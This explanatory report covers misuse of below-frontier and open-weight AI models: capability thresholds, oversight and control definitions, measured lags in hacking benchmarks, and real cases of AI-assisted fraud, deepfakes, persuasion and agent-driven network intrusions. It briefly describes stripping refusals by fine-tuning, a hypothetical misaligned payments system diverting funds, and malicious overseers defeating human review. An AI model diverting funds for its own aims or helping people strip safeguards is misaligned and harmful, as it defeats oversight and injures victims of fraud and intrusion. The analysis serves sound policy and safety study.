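# Misuse of AI models below the frontier, and whether human oversight can control them

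## What is a below-frontier model, and what would it mean to control one?

A below-frontier AI model is one that is less capable than the best models of its date, which are called frontier models. Only a few models are at the frontier at any time, so the term covers almost all the rest. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Hugging Face, a website where developers publish their work, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. Below-frontier models range from ones that run on a laptop to ones that were the best in the world a few months earlier.

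Governments and AI companies wrote many of their safety rules with the strongest models in mind. One view is that people can keep a weaker model under control if they supervise its work, test it and do not let it act on its own. Judging this view requires clear definitions of "below the frontier", "oversight" and "control", because people use these terms in several senses.

### Three meanings of "below the frontier"

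An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the program's output fits a body of examples.

People most often use "below the frontier" to compare a model with other models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, where the top American models averaged 76.2%. Such a ranking applies only to a particular date and skill, because a model can lead in spring and trail by winter without being changed, and it may be behind in hacking but level in something else.

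A capability threshold is a fixed level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which has a High level and a more severe Critical level.

A model can be below the frontier and still above a capability threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI released a flagship model, Sol, together with a cheaper one, Terra, and its fastest and most cost-efficient one, Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Luna was behind Sol at release, and it fell further behind the frontier in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Luna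 nevertheless remained above the High threshold. Only four months before Luna's release, High capability in cybersecurity had been new even for OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, covers the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. By "treating" its models as High, OpenAI commits to the safeguards for that level but leaves room for doubt about what each model can do.

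Conversely, o3 was one of the world's leading models when it came out in April 2025, but OpenAI judged that it did not reach High in any of the three areas the company tracks, the third being the ability to improve AI itself.

Comparison with a stronger model can sometimes show that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This inference is sound only if the stronger model is also below the threshold. A developer may also set more than one threshold in the same field. Anthropic has one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a further one for help with new kinds. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the first but not the second, so whether Opus 5 is "below the threshold" depends on which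 threshold is meant.

The remaining sense concerns computing power. Lawmakers want a line they can apply before anybody has tested a model, and a developer can work out in advance how much calculation the training will take. As Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats*, the European Union's AI Act puts its line for "systemic risk", a category that brings extra legal duties, at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model as

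C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 30 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's figure. Puri classes models with fewer than 30 billion parameters as "low-compute", and on this arithmetic most of them would sit well under the line.

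Compute is a proxy for ability, but the relation between them changes over time. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, for more than 5,000 openly available models. The size a model needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some of these models to the tests, and the best average was 52%, so the trend describes fairly modest performance. If this trend holds more widely, models under a fixed compute threshold will become more capable every year. A limit on training compute also doesn't account for gains made after training, such as when a model uses more computation on each answer or works with software tools. Özcan and colleagues still regard size as a usable, if imperfect, proxy. Among the ten text-generating models downloaded most from Hugging Face, they found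 some about 400 times larger than others, and models that differ so much in size are unlikely to pose the same risks.

Of these senses, only the capability threshold refers directly to harm. Being below the frontier makes a model safe only if it means the model is below the relevant capability threshold, and neither its rank nor its compute establishes that.

### Open-weight and closed models

How much anyone can supervise a model depends a good deal on who holds its weights, or trained parameters. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls or licenses. Kimi K3 is open-weight and Luna is closed, and both are below the frontier. "Open-source" is a stricter term that traditionally also covers the code and training data. Many developers who call their models open publish little beyond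 the weights.

The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, record it and close the account that sent it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses most of this control. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the model's refusals at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

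Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, say that developers will generally have no oversight of an open-weight chatbot once other people deploy it. They do not conclude that nobody should release one, but they think the decision needs a justification. A developer might argue that people cannot misuse the system in certain ways, that misuse by others is not the developer's responsibility, or, as is usual for open-source software, that the foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits. Much of the dispute over particular releases is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A related quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other resources they have.

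### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

Suppose a company uses an AI system to prepare its payments, and a clerk approves each one before the money leaves. The system might cause an accident by misreading an invoice and adding a zero. It might also be misaligned and divert funds in pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in testimony that Manheim and Homewood quote, described misalignment as the extent to which powerful AIs "act not as intended by their developers". That description also covers the extra zero if read literally, but people who worry about misalignment usually mean systems with aims of their own.

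Or the clerk might invent a supplier and have the system draw up flawless paperwork for it. This is misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. The system has made no error, and making it more accurate would help the fraud.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish misuse from accidents. Özcan and colleagues use the phrase "unintended misuse" when discussing users who weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose. Since these users intend no harm, "accident" is a better term, though the resulting model may be easier to misuse.

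### Oversight and control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using that system, for a specific task, to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor how the system operates and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar in Germany that brought together researchers from computer science, psychology, law and several other fields.

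Because oversight must be "deliberate", an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it. A colleague who happens to be looking over someone's shoulder does not count. Overseers must understand when to intervene and have the power to do so. Gaube and colleagues also expect several people to share the work. In their example, an AI tool checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who corrects a wrong result for one patient is doing real-time oversight. A developer who watches for a decline in accuracy over many patients, and retrains the tool, is doing systemic oversight, and a compliance officer may enforce the rules on the hospital and its supplier. Oversight can also succeed to different degrees. At the least, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. It is harder to catch the system's errors while it appears to be working, and harder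 still to rely on it just enough that person and machine together do better than either alone.

Manheim and Homewood define control and oversight more narrowly. Control prevents failures and acts at the operational level, before or during a system's use. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or comes after the event, often to find a failure, repair the damage or give people a reason to avoid the next one. In the payments office, a software limit that blocks any transfer above a certain sum is control, and an audit at the end of the month is oversight. An audit can still help repair the damage if the bank can reverse the transfer, but it helps much less after a leak of medical records. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, also counts as oversight, because finding a weakness prevents nothing until somebody adds a control.

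A clerk who checks payments before they go out performs real-time oversight according to Gaube and colleagues, but Manheim and Homewood would classify this as human control. Manheim and Homewood concede that the label can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Quality inspection on an assembly line, for example, can be treated as part of the line or as a separate check on it. A workable compromise is to use "human oversight" broadly, for people who have the job of watching a system and are able to step in, and "control" for the result that the harm does not happen. Whether the oversight produces control is then an open question in each case.

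Manheim and Homewood are blunt about how little the mere presence of a reviewer shows. A "human in the loop" may be there to tick a box, in a process that leaves no room for judgment. Where nothing better is available they suggest a simple measure of supervision, the product of three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation.

If the clerk sees 90% of the payments, notices 80% of the faulty ones among them and stops 95% of those, the clerk stops about 68% of all faulty payments (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68), and about a third still go through.

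### The claim in four premises

A supervised system is an AI system whose consequential outputs or actions a person reviews before they take effect. The claim that people can keep such a system under control by oversight and testing needs four premises:

1. The system's abilities are limited.
2. It does not act on its own.
3. A competent person reviews what it does.
4. Tests would reveal it if any of these were false.

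This is a reasonable start as an answer to accidents, but each premise can fail. Limited abilities cap the damage a model can do, but a weaker model may also make more mistakes. The reviewer may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities, and a careless test will make almost any model look limited.

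Misuse raises different problems for the argument. Premise 2 rules out agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal. But a person can misuse a system that only answers questions by acting on its output, as when a fraudster has it write a convincing letter and then posts the letter. Premise 4 assumes that the model in use is the one testers examined, but anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can make that false in an afternoon.

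Premise 3 has the most serious gap, because the reviewer may be the person who means harm. Gaube and colleagues define users and overseers as roles, and one person can fill both, as the radiologist in their example does. Their template for documenting oversight has an entry for the intentions of each, so they allow that intentions may matter. Manheim and Homewood list "aligned incentives" among the conditions for human control, but the failures they list for it, such as fatigue, boredom and fading skill, are those of someone who is trying to do the job. The clerk with the invented supplier examines every payment and knows exactly which ones are false, but has no intention of stopping them. Coverage and detection are perfect, but remediation is zero, so the product of the three is also zero, and further training would not change it.

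A person who runs an open-weight model at home is both its user and its only reviewer. With a closed model, the developer can also see the requests and has no stake in any fraud the user attempts.

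## How soon can anyone download what only the leading models can do today?

By most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models can do what the best closed models could do three to eight months earlier. This lag varies with the skill and the test. The same abilities take longer to reach home computers, because the strongest open-weight models are far too big to run on them.

The delay gives network defenders time to use a closed model to find and repair weak points before attackers can download one with the same hacking ability.

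### How abilities spread

Better training methods let developers make a model more capable without making it larger. The Chinese company Z.ai built its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training, in a statement quoted by SemiAnalysis. Post-training takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on particular kinds of task. Training for one skill can also improve others. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai set out to build a better programming agent and also got a model that was very good at finding security flaws.

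Newer models can also be smaller. In September 2026 the new flagship from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. It scored higher than the August version of the company's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro, at about a quarter of the price per token, according to figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis in 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026).

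In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is usually much easier than developing an ability from scratch, but it carries over only the skills that appear in the collected answers. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did well on standard tests but much worse at attacking software. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. This is a conjecture about how Moonshot trained the model. If filters slowed the spread of hacking skill, they did so only briefly, since GLM-5.3 was much better at it just weeks later.

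Compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware. The main technique, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer binary digits. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a good laptop can hold. The rounding may make the model somewhat less capable, though often not by much. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran an 8-bit version of the model, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. The testers reproduced Z.ai's scores on two tests to check that the compression had not significantly reduced performance.

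Together, such improvements produced the tenfold yearly fall that Puri measured in the model size needed for a given score. For each score, Puri took the models that had beaten it by a given date and recorded the size below which a quarter of them fell, so the trend does not depend on one unusually good small model. Each of the six tests showed a similar trend. But Puri warns that a high score does not necessarily make a model useful, even if the model was not tuned to the tests. The tests also consist of self-contained questions, so the trend provides little evidence about how small a model can be and still carry out a long attack on a network.

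Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). The leading open-weight models are much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and even at 4 bits each they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but most people who want to use it will have to rent computers to run it.

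### Tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

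Part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years in the field and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

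AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

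From these results, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier estimate comes from internal tests, but published results also show a wide gap in late 2025. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, solved 40% of the hacking problems in the Cybench benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

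AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the task results, because it has only a few such networks. A stall is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been unable to break into the next machine or may have lost track of a long operation. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

Kimi K3 came out the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. The assessment concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives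 it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a guaranteed route through it.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, the test on which Shen reported a score of 32.2%. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and asks it to build a program that exploits each one. The most serious outcome is a program that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average. The institutes had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than these figures suggest.

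Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, it was about as good as Mythos 5, a closed frontier model from June, at attacking three new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin (2026) gives the counts in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model got through the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both compromised. These networks had no active defenders either. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed frontier models had broadly held since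 July, while the models anyone could download had become more capable.

### Estimates by other groups

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. Its tests covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, in which the models are the students and the test tasks are the questions. Each model has an unknown ability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

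p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results and converted the abilities to a points scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. It then looked for the date when US models had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 92% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

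In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 and found its general ability on a level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability on a level with that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The hacking result agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks.

In October, Barry compared the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

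The shortest recent lag between closed and open-weight models is in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

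| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated network | almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
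| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | about 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, simulated networks | about 5 months, June to November |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation is real, because a model can be closer to the frontier in one skill than in another. GLM-5.2 was closer in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3 seems to have been closer in general ability, where Raschka puts it only 95 days behind at its release, yet it could not produce the most serious kind of exploit. There are fewer comparisons outside hacking. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In biology, the safety organisation SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind leading closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

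Estimates of how far V4 Pro lags behind closed models depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, it looked about as capable as closed models from two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. It scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a public science exam, and 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished CAISI test that asks a model to rewrite programs in another language. Strong models all score near the top of an easy exam. Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training text, which cannot easily happen with a private test. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, though it still depends on giving each of the five fields equal weight.

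Lags also depend on which models the testers compare. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best open-weight model only briefly, so its lag is a poor guide to what an attacker could get by picking the best available model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that an updated version was still behind the leading closed and open-weight models in all five risk areas it covers, including hacking, biology and chemistry. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no say in the findings.

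For closed models, Raschka counts only those open to the public and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 without a general release, so a count that starts at public release leaves out the time those defenders had with the model.

The measured lag also depends on when the count stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The most useful measure for defenders runs from the day they could first use the closed model to the day anyone could download an open-weight model that matched it. They learn little about how long they had to prepare from the further wait for the next open-weight release.

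### What the downloaded models cost to run

In AISI's July study, the open-weight models were much cheaper than the closed models they matched. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A full run against the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may vary.

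An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help if the model fails by chance, but much less if it stalls at the same step every time because it lacks the skill.

CAISI found a smaller price advantage when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Much of the saving in AISI's figures therefore comes from comparing against expensive closed models. Closed models also get cheaper. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023 and later offered GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many tests, for roughly a fifteenth of that price.

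Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on the simulated networks cost about $42 each, according to Martin. Lee (2026) reports a harder task in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. GLM-5.3 started from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Predicting when open-weight models would catch up

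The measured lag can be checked against April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. On CAISI's run of ExploitBench they scored 57.2% and 40.7%, while the downloadable GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% two months later. Some sceptics, whose arguments Epoch AI reviewed, thought Anthropic had exaggerated the importance of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. But even if they are right about the danger, both models were well ahead of anything people could download.

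Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to April gives a date between August and November 2026. The older lag of 6 to 10 months gives a date between October 2026 and February 2027.

AISI warned against using its result this way, saying the result was "not predictive of whether future open weight models will replicate" the April jumps. It had measured how long open-weight developers took to match closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. Those measurements don't show how long the developers would need to match a larger jump, particularly if it came from a method they did not know or could not copy by distillation.

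At the end of July, when Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, open-weight models were still clearly below the April level. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to work on its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence supports their judgement. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scores two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview. In tests by Irregular, a security research firm, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled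 tests, researchers say* (2026) reported. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had completed any attack in Irregular's multi-stage suite.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November and equalled Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests. So open-weight models came close to the April level after about five months and had probably reached it after seven, towards the end of the predicted period. The second estimate is uncertain because the comparison with Mythos Preview is indirect and rests on a handful of successful runs. The forecast was right, but a single case is not enough to establish a general rule.

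The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, gives January to April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects, according to Martin, that open-weight models will probably reach today's closed frontier in 2027. AISI's warning applies to this forecast too. Astra can get through a network that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to get through, and nobody yet knows how hard it will be to repeat that step.

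## What crimes and attacks are models below the frontier already used for?

People use below-frontier models to write scam messages, imitate voices, make fake sexual images, produce political propaganda and break into computer networks. Most of these uses need only a small model, and one image model still in circulation dates from 2019. Hacking requires a more capable model. When investigators could identify the model used in the network attacks of autumn 2026, it was usually a larger Chinese one that is cheap to use.

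Official statistics on frauds and break-ins seldom record whether the criminal used AI, so there is better evidence of what these models can do than of how often criminals use them.

### Fraud and phishing

Phishing messages trick people into handing over money, passwords or access. In spear-phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person or company. This takes fluent writing, some facts about the target and the patience to keep up a correspondence.

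Small language models write fluently, but the best experimental evidence on phishing comes from a closed model. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 could write spear-phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri argues that small models can probably do this too, because several open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. This is plausible, but the votes measure general quality, and Puri cites no experiment that tested a small model's phishing emails on people.

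The FBI put losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier, at $2.9 billion in 2023. SlashNext, a company that sells protection against phishing, reported a 1,265% rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023, the period in which ChatGPT came out. Neither figure separates AI-written messages from the rest, so they don't show how much of the fraud or phishing is due to AI. AI makes such messages cheaper to produce, but business email compromise worked well before language models could help. In 2015, criminals posing as employees of the network equipment maker Ubiquiti got the company to transfer more than $46 million.

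### Cloned voices

A voice-cloning model imitates a particular person's voice, often using clips from social media. In one type of fraud, a criminal uses the cloned voice to leave distressed voicemails asking that person's relatives for money. A live call is harder because the system has to transcribe what the relative says, compose a reply and speak it within a second or two.

The models that generate the sound can be tiny. Warren and colleagues (2024) tested listeners on fake recordings from a collection made with lightweight open models. One of these, MelGAN, has fewer than 10 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a small language model. According to Puri, the listeners recognised the fakes only about 60% of the time. A parent who gets a call from a frightened voice may do worse because they aren't expecting a fake, though they also know the real voice better than a stranger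 would.

In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, 25% of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Puri overstates this result by describing the fraud as affecting about a quarter of Americans, since one victim may have dozens of acquaintances. The survey answers are also unreliable if respondents can't consistently recognise a cloned voice.

### Sexual images

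DeepNude, an app from 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. It used a variant of pix2pix, an image model light enough to run on ordinary hardware. People downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The original page closed, but copies soon appeared on other sites. Puri reports that clones are still in use, so progress at the frontier has not made the old model less harmful.

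Some criminals use such images for sextortion, threatening to publish them unless the victim pays. In February 2023 the FBI and police agencies in other countries warned of a global crisis of financial sextortion. Puri says generative models are fuelling the crisis. But criminals can also extort money with real pictures, so the number of sextortion cases doesn't measure AI misuse.

Fake images can be hard to recognise. Bray and colleagues (2023) showed people faces generated by StyleGAN2, a model with fewer than a billion parameters. Participants identified the fakes about 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. But a fake sexual image can humiliate someone even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so a crude model may be enough to cause this harm.

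Offenders can also use image models to make sexual images of children, including from ordinary photographs of real children. If the model runs on the offender's own computer, no company can block the requests or report them.

### Political persuasion

Small models do well in persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how much single political messages from models of different sizes changed people's views. According to Puri, open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group and matched many larger models. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 was better at changing attitudes and behaviour than people paid to persuade.

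An effect in an experiment may not carry over to an election, where voters can scroll past a message and will see many others that contradict it. Puri's example of a real campaign is a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages on the Brexit referendum in two weeks. Puri writes that the campaign is thought to have influenced the result, but the number of posts doesn't show whether anyone voted differently. The campaign also predated capable language models, so its operators managed that volume without them.

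### How much computing these campaigns would need

Puri estimated what it would take for one person to repeat four past campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The table gives the size of each campaign and the pace that size implies.

| Campaign | Simulated workload | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquiti fraud, 2015 | about 10,000 emails in two weeks | one every 2 minutes |
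| DeepNude, 2019 | about 100,000 images in a month | one every 26 seconds |
| Brexit posts | about 65,000 posts in two weeks | one every 19 seconds |
| Voice-cloning fraud, 2023 | a live conversation | a reply within 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri divided each campaign into tasks, such as writing an email, generating an image or transcribing a few seconds of speech. Running typical open models on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, Puri measured how many operations each task took. The speed a campaign needs is then

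required speed = (operations for all tasks) ÷ (time available).

Puri used the same method to calculate how fast the chip has to move data in and out of memory. Because the details of each campaign are uncertain, the simulation repeatedly drew the model size, message length and other quantities at random from plausible ranges. Puri then widened the range that held 95% of the results tenfold in each direction, to allow for work the simulation left out, such as researching the victims, and for more efficient software.

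For every campaign, a single V100 GPU or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle much of the estimated range of computing needs. Ten V100s would exceed even the highest estimates, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. This is unsurprising given the campaigns' modest pace. At the heavy end of Puri's range for phishing, the model writes 25,000 texts of 500 tokens in 15 days, or about ten tokens a second, which is perhaps twice as fast as a person reads.

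The result assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the campaigns to succeed, but Puri did not test this. Puri calls the assumption "not totally proven" and adds that if such models are not good enough yet, they probably soon will be. The assumption is best supported for fake nude images, because DeepNude was a small model, and least supported for spear-phishing, where the evidence comes from Claude 3.5.

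Criminals also need more than computing. In the Ubiquiti simulation, Puri assumed that the attacker already had access to the company's email accounts, and the model only wrote to the employees. A real attacker would have to get into those accounts and move the stolen money somewhere safe.

### Attacks on computer networks

Most of the recent network attacks for which officials have named the software involved ARTEX. This program takes a goal in plain language and has AI agents pursue it with hacking tools. It contains no model, so users connect it to one from an outside provider. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) describes how it spread. A developer published ARTEX in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already made copies, as happened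 with DeepNude. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

The FBI links a program called ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. Attackers also used it against customers of a ConnectWise backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. Some attackers gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it. The FBI believes the program lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

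State-backed groups use it too. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike says that a group linked to China combined ARTEX with a DeepSeek model to target more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, though no government or victim had confirmed its findings by early November. On 6 December, Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials had tied ARTEX to breaches at the CIA and FBI.

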